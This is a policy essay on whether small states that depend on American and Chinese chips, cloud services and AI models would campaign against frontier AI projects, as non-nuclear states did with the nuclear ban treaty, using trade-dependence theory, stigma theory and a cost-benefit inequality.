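# Whether dependence on American and Chinese AI keeps small states from campaigning against frontier AI projects

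## Nuclear non-possessors, the ban treaty and the comparison with AI

In 2017, states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which outlaws such weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The members went ahead without them because they believed that enough countries acting together could make nuclear weapons shameful to own.

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and some aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Efforts of this kind, whether a company or a government runs them, are frontier AI projects. Most states have none and could not start one, but they could still campaign against the projects of others, as states without nuclear weapons did.

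Countries without nuclear weapons lost little by condemning them, but it is less clear whether they would condemn frontier AI projects. Many of them depend on American or Chinese chips, cloud services and AI models, and count on AI for economic growth, so they would be condemning their own suppliers. The problem looks worst for small states, those too small to build frontier AI or to bargain alone with Washington or Beijing. A "middle power" such as Canada or Germany has more room to object. If dependence keeps small states quiet, a campaign on the nuclear model loses most of the governments it would need. Otherwise, those governments have some influence over projects in which they have no other say. No study appears to have tested this directly, and the nuclear ban treaty is the obvious case to start from.

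### What the treaty prohibits

Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book (2026), forbids parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons, to use or threaten to use them, or to let another state station them on their territory. Parties also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do these things. A nuclear-armed state can join if it takes its weapons off operational status at once and destroys them by a deadline under a binding plan. Parties must help people harmed by nuclear use or testing, and they may not attach reservations to the treaty. The treaty creates no new inspection system. Parties keep their existing agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and any that lack a full agreement must conclude one.

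Article 12 of the TPNW obliges each party to encourage states outside the treaty to join. Under the action plan that members adopted in Vienna in 2022, they are to do this through diplomatic approaches, visits to the capitals of non-members, joint statements, and efforts to win votes in the General Assembly. Joining the TPNW therefore commits a state to campaigning, and it is in doubt whether small states would campaign against frontier AI projects.

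### How non-possessors adopted it

The ban treaty grew out of frustration with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Under the NPT, five states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promise to pursue disarmament in good faith, while every other member promises never to acquire any. By the 2010s many of the other members thought the five were not keeping their promise. Three conferences, in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014, shifted the discussion from deterrence to what nuclear explosions do to people and the environment.

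*Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, an overview by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that some 160 states endorsed the humanitarian approach at the NPT's 2015 review conference. The conference nevertheless ended without an agreed final document. Supporters then moved to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide and no single government can block. In 2016 a working group there voted 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions, to recommend negotiating a ban. All 22 opponents were US allies. The nine nuclear-armed states did not attend the working group or the negotiations of March to July 2017, and most NATO members also stayed away from the negotiations.

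Accounts agree that the nuclear possessors were absent from the 2017 talks on the ban treaty, and most call this a boycott. Williams (2026), in *On Theories of Change*, disputes that the possessors coordinated one, based on interviews with American officials who dealt with the treaty at the time. Those officials had a stake in how the story is told. South Africa's delegate said on the last day of the talks that her country had faced "incredible" pressure not to take part.

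The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to the official count in the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. The Netherlands requested the recorded vote and voted against, mainly because Article 1 conflicted with its NATO commitments. Singapore abstained, citing the rushed talks and legal uncertainty about how the treaty would fit with older ones. Other accounts often get the vote slightly wrong. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, give "122 states (against one)", which omits Singapore's abstention. The 122 were also not necessarily all UN member states, since the conference had given the State of Palestine, an observer, the right to vote.

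Voting for a treaty commits a government to less than signing it, and signing commits it to less than ratifying. By 10 March 2026, 95 states had signed the nuclear ban treaty and 74 had become parties. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, the president of the General Assembly put the figures at 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Sweden and Switzerland both spoke in favour of adoption in 2017, with many reservations, but neither had signed by March 2026. Ghana signed on the opening day and took eight years to ratify. Slow legislatures explain some of these gaps, but some surely arise because support weakens as it becomes more binding. Anyone counting governments "in favour" of an AI ban would need to specify whether they mean votes, signatures or ratifications.

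### Shame as the purpose

Nobody involved expected the nuclear powers to sign. The disarmament group Article 36 had argued for going ahead without them four years earlier. Its *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) conceded that a ban would not guarantee elimination, but claimed that it would strengthen norms against the weapons and make their use less likely. In their Vienna declaration of 2022, the parties gave their aim as "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons".

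Stigmatization, in this sense, is a campaign to get people widely to see an activity, and those who pursue it, as illegitimate and shameful, whether or not the pursuers agree to stop. Sauer and Reveraert take the idea from sociology, where Erving Goffman described a stigma as a deeply discrediting attribute. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan break the process into steps. A group labels some difference, attaches a bad stereotype to the label, separates "them" from "us", and then lowers the standing of those it has labeled. Campaigners against nuclear weapons hope that stigma will then lead possessor states to change their policy, either because voters and legislators start to find the arsenal embarrassing or because leaders want to regain the good standing they lost by keeping it.

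Link and Phelan add the condition that the labelling group must have power over the group it labels. This fits the nuclear case badly, because states without the bomb are mostly the weaker side. Sauer and Reveraert answer with Hannah Arendt's notion of power as the ability to act in concert. They argue that the non-possessors always outnumbered the possessors, but first used their numbers properly with the ban treaty. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on enough states taking part. If suppliers could pressure members of an AI coalition into leaving one at a time, the coalition would lose its only power.

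Malaysia's delegate said in 2017 that the ban treaty stigmatized nuclear weapons rather than the states that hold them. Sauer and Reveraert think this makes no sense from the non-possessors' side, since the whole purpose is to change what the possessors do. Their logic seems right, but Malaysia's wording is diplomatically useful because it lets a government condemn a weapon without naming a partner. A state that buys its AI from an American company would have even more reason to use such wording.

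The nuclear-armed states have not accepted the stigma so far. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never become parties to the treaty. Sauer and Reveraert call this a rejection of the stigma, and they accept that stigma cannot work on a state that sees its weapons as a source of prestige. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a Washington think tank, judged North Korea the least susceptible to this kind of pressure and liberal democracies more susceptible. If that carries over to AI, a campaign would put more pressure on American projects than on Chinese ones. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the total is likely to grow. But more than seventy states were willing to join in the shaming, whether or not it works.

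### Why it cost most parties little

Nearly all parties to the ban treaty had given up the bomb decades earlier, under the NPT. Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons* described the proposed ban as "an extension of existing nuclear-free commitments". Many parties had also made such commitments through regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, of which Latin America's is the oldest. Non-nuclear members of the NPT already had a duty to accept IAEA safeguards. The new treaty barred countries like Costa Rica and Samoa from having weapons that they could not have acquired anyway and had already renounced.

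These countries also earned no income from warheads, and the prohibitions in Article 1 cover only weapons and other explosive devices, not power reactors or medical isotopes. The United Nations' *Opening of Eleventh Review Conference of Parties to Treaty on Non-Proliferation* lists cooperation in the peaceful use of nuclear energy among the NPT's objectives. A state could denounce France's arsenal and keep buying French reactor technology without contradicting itself.

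The negotiators also left out some clauses that would have made the treaty more burdensome for its members. Argentina and Iran regretted that the text did not mention the transit of nuclear weapons, and Ecuador would have liked it to cover transit and financing. A ban on transit could have complicated port visits by the navies of nuclear powers, and a ban on financing could have affected banks and pension funds. Peru's delegate took the general rule against assistance to cover transit, though the treaty doesn't state this.

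So backing the ban had drawbacks, though they were small. Umbrella states, the non-possessors that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence, risked losing that protection and mostly stayed out of the treaty. In October 2020 the United States urged countries that had already joined to withdraw. The parties complained in their Vienna declaration that some nuclear-armed states were discouraging others from joining.

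### The AI case beside it

The same four considerations give different results for AI. A country's dependence on a provider state (the United States or China, where the firms that supply AI are based) consists of what it would lose if the supply stopped and how much of that it could replace from elsewhere. Countries vary a good deal on both, so the AI entries below describe a typical small state.

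| | Condemning nuclear weapons | Condemning frontier AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What the state gives up | An option it had already renounced under the NPT | No project of its own, but perhaps access to better models later, if the campaign succeeds |
| What it buys from those it would condemn | Ordinary trade and, for some, military protection; never the weapons | Chips, cloud services and AI models, often from the very firms that run the projects |
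| What benefits it expects from the technology | None from the weapons, unless an ally's arsenal protects it | Economic growth and better public services |
| Who could retaliate | The nuclear powers, through diplomacy, aid and defence ties | The provider state, through export restrictions, and the firms, by cutting off service |

The nuclear and AI cases are nearly the same in the first row of the table, and most of the difference is in the second and third. States without nuclear weapons did not buy warheads from those that had them, but a health ministry may buy access to a frontier model from the same company that its government wants to stop training such models.

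The contrast is weaker than it looks in a table, for two reasons. First, the states that joined the TPNW also relied on the nuclear powers for trade and, in many cases, aid, so a fair comparison is between two kinds of reliance. Second, an AI ban need not cover everything. A government could call for a ban on superintelligence and still use today's translation and diagnostic tools, much as the TPNW's members kept their reactors. It is uncertain how well that distinction would work in practice. Inspectors know how to check the physical boundary between a reactor and a bomb, whereas a company's next model is often a larger version of its last.

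### Silence, a call for control, a ban campaign

A small state can respond to frontier AI projects in three ways. It can say nothing. It can call for control, asking for testing, standards or oversight without condemning the projects or asking that they stop. Or it can join a ban campaign, which seeks to have the projects, or superintelligence, prohibited and treated as illegitimate. Asking only whether small states "speak up" about AI would miss the difference between the last two.

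The 2016 working group on nuclear disarmament had something close to all of these. Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa argued for a ban. States that relied on an ally's weapons argued for a "building-blocks" approach, a series of smaller measures that did not yet challenge the legitimacy of the arsenals. Other states did not attend. The more dependent governments therefore asked for milder measures, and if dependence works the same way in AI, one would expect small states to make many calls for control and few demands for a ban.

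Each kind of conduct has several possible causes. A government may be silent because it fears its supplier, has no diplomat to spare for the subject, thinks the projects are a good idea, or has no campaign to join. For decades after 1970, the non-possessors did little together beyond sponsoring non-binding resolutions. According to Sauer and Reveraert, they found common ground only from 2010 onward, when they could organize around the humanitarian argument. An observer in 1995 could easily have concluded that reliance on the great powers had silenced them permanently.

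Calls for control are just as hard to interpret. A state may call for oversight because it thinks oversight is enough, or because it wants a ban but doesn't dare to ask for one, and its statement may be worded the same in both cases. Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether states with less to lose if the US or China cut off their access to AI go further than those with more to lose, and whether the same government asks for more when it speaks as part of a large group.

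## Why dependence might silence a state, and why it might not

Comparing states that have more to lose with states that have less to lose is only useful with a theory of how dependence affects a government. Economists and political scientists have worked on such theories since the 1940s, mostly about trade, oil and banking. Their ideas apply fairly well to AI, and some give reasons to expect dependent states to protest.

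### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade makes a country powerful in two ways. It brings in goods the country can use to strengthen itself, such as metals for armaments, and it gives other countries something to lose, which Hirschman called the influence effect. Any government can stop its trade with another, but the influence this gives depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how slow and painful it would be for the partner to trade with someone else. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which in the 1930s bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and its neighbours. This trade was a small share of Germany's total, so stopping it would have hurt those countries far more than Germany.

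Hirschman also saw that influence can work without any threat. People who depend on trade with a country become a lobby for good relations with it. In a small state today, they might be local firms that resell American or Chinese cloud services, or a digital ministry that has built its plans on a foreign model. A foreign minister could drop a critical speech because of them, even if the provider state never said anything.

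Economists have only recently returned to Hirschman's 1945 book, which "sank like a stone", according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*. David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have tested some of its predictions by measuring how much pressure each country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their measure covers trade in general, whereas dependence on AI involves a few products in which American firms are unusually strong. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to assume that Washington can pressure every country on every issue.

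Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive if a change abroad hurts it before it has had time to adjust, and vulnerable if the change still hurts after it has adjusted. A tax office whose American AI model stops working tomorrow is sensitive, but if it can move to another model within a month, it is not very vulnerable. Vulnerability gives a supplier lasting leverage, but a government with an election next month may still care a lot about a month of disruption.

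### Cutting off a customer through a hub

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly thought about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks. Banking, data traffic and some supply chains tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains from joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in the network gives. A state can have that advantage without ever shutting anyone out.

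Their clearest example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 2012 it expelled as many as 30 Iranian banks. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it threatened to bring the restrictions back, and the European Union resisted. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. European governments, which have far more influence than any small state, could not keep those institutions connected to a network based on their own territory.

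A state with a hub nearby can control it only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the orders. Farrell and Newman use the internet as an example of the second condition failing. The big online companies were American, but the United States had few legal tools for making them exclude other countries. Successive administrations also thought that an open internet served American business and foreign policy. So Washington did not use the chokepoint, but it used the panopticon heavily. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, described this surveillance as "a home game for us."

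For advanced chips, the United States meets both conditions, since export law allows it to refuse a sale. Panopticon effects matter too, because a small government that plans a campaign by email on American cloud servers may be showing its plans to the people it means to criticize.

The theory has limits that bear on AI. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many sellers to have a single point of control. Open-weight models are closer to oil than to SWIFT in this respect, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot take back a copy, though running one still takes chips. A provider state that used its position to punish every critic would also give its customers a reason to switch to competitors.

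More importantly, the theory explains when a state *can* cut others off, and its cases involve sanctions and counterterrorism. This doesn't show that the United States or China would cut off a country for giving a speech about superintelligence.

### What shaming can do to a powerful state

A small state will also ask whether a campaign would achieve anything, which depends partly on how the governments behind frontier AI projects would respond to stigma. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen 2014) builds on Goffman to distinguish three responses, with an example of each.

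West Germany recognized its stigma after the Second World War. It accepted the judgement of the countries that had condemned it and worked to regain their acceptance, joining the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955. Austria rejected its stigma, accepting the standard but denying that it fell short and suggesting that its critics had the same faults. Cuba turned its exclusion into a source of pride, which Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatization. A later thesis on Russia and the West, *Stigmatisation in international relations*, adds evasion as a fourth response.

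A provider state could respond to a campaign in either of the last two ways Adler-Nissen describes. It could agree that reckless AI development is shameful but insist that its own companies are careful, which would at least accept the campaign's standard. Or it could celebrate its frontier projects as a national achievement and call the critics enemies of progress, in which case the stigma might fall on the critics. Adler-Nissen warns that this can happen because states often disagree about what behaviour is normal. States have barely begun to agree on what is normal in AI development.

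In her account, how a target responds depends largely on its resources and on whether it shares the norm behind the stigma. She notes that very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. West Germany was defeated and occupied and needed its critics' acceptance, whereas the United States and China need very little from most of the states that might condemn them.

The Russian case is also discouraging. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, many states isolated it diplomatically and imposed sanctions, but it still invaded Ukraine in 2022. *When Stigmatization Fails* attributes this mainly to penalties that were too weak and to the difficulty of keeping together a committed "audience of normals", Adler-Nissen's term for the states that try to impose a stigma. Russia's counter-stigmatization also played some part. Small states campaigning against frontier AI would start with a weaker audience.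 If dependence keeps some of them out, the rest have less chance of success, which gives them a reason to stay out too.

Adler-Nissen's theory is about states, however, and companies run many frontier projects. A company has staff, investors and customers who can leave, so stigma might affect it sooner than it affects its government, though her theory does not establish whether it would.

### A rule for deciding

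It is possible to put these considerations into one inequality. A state campaigns if

pL + v > qD(1 − s)

where

- p is the amount by which its own campaigning lowers the chance of a disaster from frontier AI;
- L is what it would lose in that disaster;
- v is what it gains from campaigning whatever the outcome, such as standing abroad or votes at home, minus the cost of its diplomats' time;
- q is the chance that campaigning leads the provider state to cut it off;
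- D is the value of the AI supplies it would lose;
- s is the share of that value it could replace.

The left side is the expected benefit of campaigning and the right side is the expected loss. Hirschman's influence effect is on the right, in D and s. Keohane and Nye's sensitivity is roughly D, and their vulnerability is roughly D(1 − s). Farrell and Newman's theory concerns q, because a state without a hub to close cannot retaliate this way. It also concerns s, because hubs are hard to replace. Adler-Nissen's theory concerns p.

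Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose D is 4% of GDP, which is within the range of economists' estimates of what AI may add to output, q is 10%, and s is 50%. The expected cost is then 10% × 4% × 50%, or 0.2% of GDP. Suppose also that the disaster would cost half of GDP and that the state's campaigning lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit is then 0.2% × 50%, or 0.1% of GDP.

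So the state stays silent unless v exceeds 0.1% of GDP. For a country with a $20 billion economy, the campaign would have to earn more than $20 million worth of goodwill, which seems a lot for one that annoys a major trading partner.

I would not put much weight on the exact result, because it is sensitive to the assumptions. The calculation treats a cut-off and a disaster as lasting equally long. If the cut-off lasted three years and the damage from the disaster thirty, the benefit would be five times the cost instead of half of it. But 0.2 percentage points is a generous guess for one small state, and at a hundredth of that, v would have to cover nearly all of the cost. Ministers may also give the cost more weight than the benefit, because voters would blame a minister for losing the country's cloud contract, but hardly for failing to prevent a disaster that every other government also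 failed to prevent.

Each row of the table after the first changes only the quantities in its brackets, leaving the rest as above.

| Case | Expected cost (% of GDP) | Expected benefit (% of GDP) | v needed (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.1 | over 0.1 |
| Coalition makes retaliation unlikely (q = 2%) | 0.04 | 0.1 | none |
| Fifty states all campaign, or none does (p = 2%) | 0.2 | 1 | none |
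| Open-weight models replace more (s = 80%) | 0.08 | 0.1 | none |
| Credible threat (q = 50%) | 1 | 0.1 | over 0.9 |
| Call for control only (p = 0.05%, q = 1%) | 0.02 | 0.025 | none |
| Nuclear non-possessor outside an alliance (D near 0) | near 0 | 0.1 | none |

A coalition lowers q for each member, because a provider state loses little by punishing one customer but would lose fifty customers by punishing fifty. In the starting example, the state begins to speak once q drops below 5%. A coalition can also raise p if its members agree that nobody starts until everybody has joined, since each government then weighs the effect of the whole group. Treaties often contain a mild version of this condition. The TPNW, for example, took effect only after fifty states had ratified it. But a coalition protects its members only if they hold firm, and a provider state can offer each of them a private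 deal.

Open-weight models raise s, the share of its AI supplies that a state can replace. In the example, the cost and benefit of campaigning are equal when s is 75%, and above that the state campaigns. The option of buying from the other provider state also raises s, but less so the more even-handed the campaign is. A government that condemns only American projects can turn to China, while one that condemns frontier projects everywhere offends both suppliers.

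A credible threat is the most effective way to silence a state, but it may leave no trace, because a government that gives in is never punished. A lack of recorded retaliation therefore doesn't show that there was nothing to fear. But a provider state loses something if the target defies its threat, and it is doubtful that Washington would give up a market over a UN speech. The risk of retaliation is probably greater for a country that leads a campaign than for the thirtieth to join.

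Both sides of the inequality shrink when a state calls for control. Testing standards barely offend the provider state, so q is close to zero, and a government can get much of the diplomatic credit at little risk. Dependent states that worry somewhat about AI would then often choose this option, much as the nuclear umbrella states did when they asked for "building blocks".

A nuclear non-possessor outside an alliance got no weapons or protection from the states it condemned, so D was close to zero. The cost was therefore also close to zero, however likely retaliation was, and even a tiny v was enough. For an umbrella state, D was the value of its ally's protection, which little could replace. The inequality fits the way the 2016 working group split. The fit is weaker if D includes everything a great power could take away, such as aid and access to markets. Then D was never zero for the non-possessors,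 and their costs were low because retaliation was unlikely. Under this broader definition, D is also larger for AI, since a provider state could retaliate with tariffs.

### Other reasons to stay silent

A state could be silent for reasons unrelated to its suppliers, and several of these would look the same to an outside observer.

Free-riding is one reason a state might stay silent. If a campaign made frontier AI safer, every country would benefit, including those that kept quiet. Suppose again that fifty states together could lower the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, but this time each decides alone. Each state's contribution is 0.04 points, worth 0.02% of its GDP. Even with q at only 2%, speaking costs it 0.04% of GDP, so each stays silent, although each would gain 1% of GDP if all of them spoke. Small states are the most tempted to free-ride because their contributions matter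 least.

Free-riding cannot fully explain the silence, because it was just as tempting with nuclear weapons. No single ratification by a small country makes nuclear war noticeably less likely, yet more than seventy states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They must have valued something else about joining, and they had little to lose by it. If the same governments are silent about AI, either they have more to lose by campaigning or they see less value in it. They could easily see less value in it, because there has been no AI counterpart to the decades of testimony from Hiroshima and from people near test sites.

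A government may also sincerely think that frontier AI will do more good than harm. The inequality as written leaves out the benefits a state would lose if its campaign succeeded and the models were not built, and these can matter more than retaliation. For example, a government might give frontier AI a 10% chance of causing a disaster costing half of GDP, and a 90% chance of raising GDP by 6%. Its expected loss is 5% of GDP and its expected gain is 5.4%, so it would not campaign for a ban even if retaliation were impossible.

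Doubt about the risk has a similar effect. The 0.2 points in the starting example could come from a campaign that removes a fiftieth of a 10% chance of disaster. A government that puts the chance at 1% would expect a tenth of the benefit, or 0.01% of GDP. Ministers who have heard experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible might well put it that low.

Dependence is hard to separate from these motives. A country that buys a lot of AI usually does so because its leaders expect a lot from it, so finding that heavy buyers are quieter would not show that they were afraid. Hirschman's lobbies add to the difficulty, because years of buying can change what a government believes. States with almost no AI to lose are more informative. If they are as silent as the heavy buyers, fear of losing supplies cannot explain their silence. But many of them are also the poorest states, with the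 fewest diplomats, which could also keep them quiet.

### Dependence as a grievance

Hirschman himself came to doubt that dependence simply produces obedience. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the small country in a lopsided relationship thinks about the large one constantly and looks for ways to loosen the tie, while the large one is busy elsewhere. That gives the weaker side some advantage, at least over time.

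Dependence can provoke protest, as Farrell and Newman describe among the targets of weaponized networks. When American sanctions on Iran were reimposed in 2018, France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, began discussing whether Europe needed payment channels of its own. Both ministers were complaining about dependence on American finance. But France and Germany can make such complaints more easily than Malawi or Fiji can, so the episode is weak evidence about small states.

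In the inequality, a grievance is part of v, and it may grow with D. In the starting example, each extra 1% of GDP in AI supplies adds 0.05% to the expected cost of speaking. If that extra 1% adds more than 0.05% to the political reward for standing up to the supplier, more dependent states will campaign more. Carrying out a threat can also lead a state to campaign more, because a state that has already lost its supplies has little left to lose unless the provider state offers to restore them.

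A government that resents its dependence on American models is likely to want cheaper access, or chips and models of its own, rather than a ban. Maas, similarly, wanted a European alternative to SWIFT, not an end to international payments. States without nuclear weapons also resented inequality, but they had already renounced the bomb, so asking the possessors to give it up was the natural way to demand equal treatment. Very few states have renounced advanced AI, and for those that still hope to get it, equal treatment means getting a share. Resentment would push them towards a ban only if they came to believe that they would never get a share worth having, or that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever owned it.

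## How much small states depend on American and Chinese AI

Nobody appears to have measured what a small state would lose in a cut-off (D in the inequality) or what share of that loss it could replace (s). Researchers have instead counted who makes the chips, who owns the data centres and who trains the models. These counts indicate fairly reliably where a state's AI comes from, but are less useful for estimating what the state would lose without it.

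### Chips

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) estimates that the American company Nvidia has about 80% of the world market for AI GPUs, but Dale warns that estimates vary with the method of counting. Huawei, the main Chinese maker, has a small share worldwide, though one source he cites gives it 75% of the market in China. A few companies in Canada, South Korea and Britain also make AI chips, but Dale thinks they are too risky for national infrastructure.

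Huawei is the obvious alternative for a small state that fears losing American chips, but political pressure can keep it from switching. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system would run on Huawei servers, then quickly withdrew the plan under American pressure. The United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

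### Data centres and cloud regions

Most users in small states rent time on accelerators in someone else's data centre, usually from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Alibaba. The most careful study of where these data centres are and who owns them is *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), from the University of Oxford. It examines how much AI computing capacity is on each country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supply the chips. The data come from the customer websites of nine cloud providers (three American, three Chinese and three European) that together hold about 70% of the world market.

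ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and that 132 of them, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. In 24 of those countries, some of the chips were suited to training models. The other nine had only chips suited to inference, which means running a finished model. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

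Ownership is even more concentrated. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions and Chinese companies 39, together 95% of the total. European companies ran the other six. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data, attributes over 95% of the world's accelerators to American makers. The Decoder puts the number of host countries in the census at 32, and Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* puts it at 34.

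The Oxford team could tell whether a region offered AI chips but not how many, so a region with a few dozen counts as much as one with 100,000. The OECD's *AI compute*, a database that automates the same method, has the same limit, because cloud companies do not publish the numbers. The census also left out small local providers and is becoming outdated. Six large cloud companies opened 15 new regions in 2025, up from eight in 2024, and S&P Global (2026) lists Mexico, New Zealand and Thailand among the new locations.

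Weighing data centres by investment value avoids some of these problems. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 to cover 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects that reports linked to AI, the American share of the value was 56% and the Chinese share almost zero, though the researchers think they missed many Chinese projects. They found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total value. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value was about 75%.

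The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If an American company runs a data centre in Nairobi, the US government has some legal hold over it, whatever Kenyan law says. A government that paid for a local data centre to gain independence may therefore be less independent than it expected.

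States without data centres can still use AI because computing power is easy to sell across borders. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud service exports. Low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity (space where customers install their own servers) in June 2025. A poor state's ministries are therefore likely to depend on servers abroad, beyond the reach of their own police and courts.

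Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, studied 37 countries that hosted American or Chinese cloud data centres in October 2023. Countries that imported more from one of the two powers hosted more of its data centres, and countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host that power's companies. The researchers conclude that host governments steer towards the power they trust more, and that they have more choice than when only American hubs existed. The data cover a single point in time, and the finding may not extend to the poorest states because the study included only countries rich enough to attract a data centre. But a government that could choose its supplier can probably also change it.

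### Models

Users reach a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, through servers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can withdraw access at any time. Developers cannot take back an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded.

American companies such as Meta released the first prominent open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead, including Alibaba with Qwen, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot with Kimi K3. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some Chinese models, especially open ones, may already have overtaken leading rivals in adoption. The claim is hard to confirm because anyone can copy and share a downloaded model, so no developer has a full list of the governments that use one.

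How well an open-weight model could replace a closed one depends on the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports July 2026 tests by the British and American governments of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. On 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models averaged about 20 successes. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these results compare maximum ability rather than what a customer would get.

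A health ministry wants AI for tasks very different from hacking, such as translating leaflets or sorting letters. Older models already do these tasks well, so the gap between open and closed models is probably smaller for them than for hacking. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail closed ones by an average of 15 months across benchmarks in general.

### Singapore, Kenya and Ghana

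Singapore, a small, rich state with a strong civil service, can adapt AI models to its region but cannot compete with the companies at the frontier. Tanner and colleagues class it as a leader in human and institutional capacity that still relies on other countries for essentials such as chips. According to Dale, it is spending more than $743 million on AI over five years, and about $53 million on a project to build a language model for Southeast Asia. Its SEA-LION model supports 11 regional languages. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, more than a thousand times the language project's budget.

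Singapore has both American and Chinese suppliers, because Amazon and Alibaba both sell cloud services from data centres there. Richardson and colleagues found a mix of American and Chinese operators in only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia). Singapore's absence from that list shows how much a sample built from public reports can miss.

Kenya also has both American and Chinese operators, with the Americans holding the larger share of the investment. But none of the nine providers in the Oxford census offered AI chips there. Two Kenyan start-ups, Qhala and Amini, work at night, when renting foreign computing capacity is cheaper. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans five data centres on the continent with support from Nvidia and Google, but it estimates they will meet only a fraction of demand. Kenya therefore has few alternatives to foreign AI, but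 it probably uses much less of it than Singapore.

Richardson and colleagues found Chinese data centre operators in Ghana and no American ones. Ghana is also a party to the nuclear ban treaty, so it has shown some willingness to condemn what the great powers do. Huawei is trying to fit Chinese chips into existing African data centres, according to The Decoder. Lacina Koné of Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, sees this as a practical workaround and says that Africa is open to any supplier that can deliver GPUs. But a Ghanaian civil servant can still use ChatGPT and depend on an American company, whoever runs the country's data centres. Ownership of local data centres is therefore a poor guide to whether a government would be more afraid to offend China or the United States.

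If only present use mattered, Ghana and Kenya would find it easier than Singapore to campaign against frontier AI projects, because they use less AI and so have less to lose. But their governments may care more about the AI they hope to have.

### What they expect AI to add

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, has produced something close to an estimate of D for Singapore. It calculated that overly restrictive AI sovereignty policies could cost the country US$23.5 billion of GDP by 2035, or 3.2% of its economy, according to Techgoondu's *With global uncertainty, AI sovereignty bubbles up as a priority in Asia-Pacific* (2026). The consultancy was arguing for open markets, and it modelled Singapore choosing to shut out foreign suppliers. If a supplier left without warning, the short-run damage could be worse. If only one supplier left, the damage would be smaller, because others could replace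 it.

If D is 3.2% instead of the 4% in the starting example, the expected cost of campaigning falls from 0.2% to 0.16% of GDP. That is still more than the expected benefit of 0.1%, so the state would need some other reward for campaigning.

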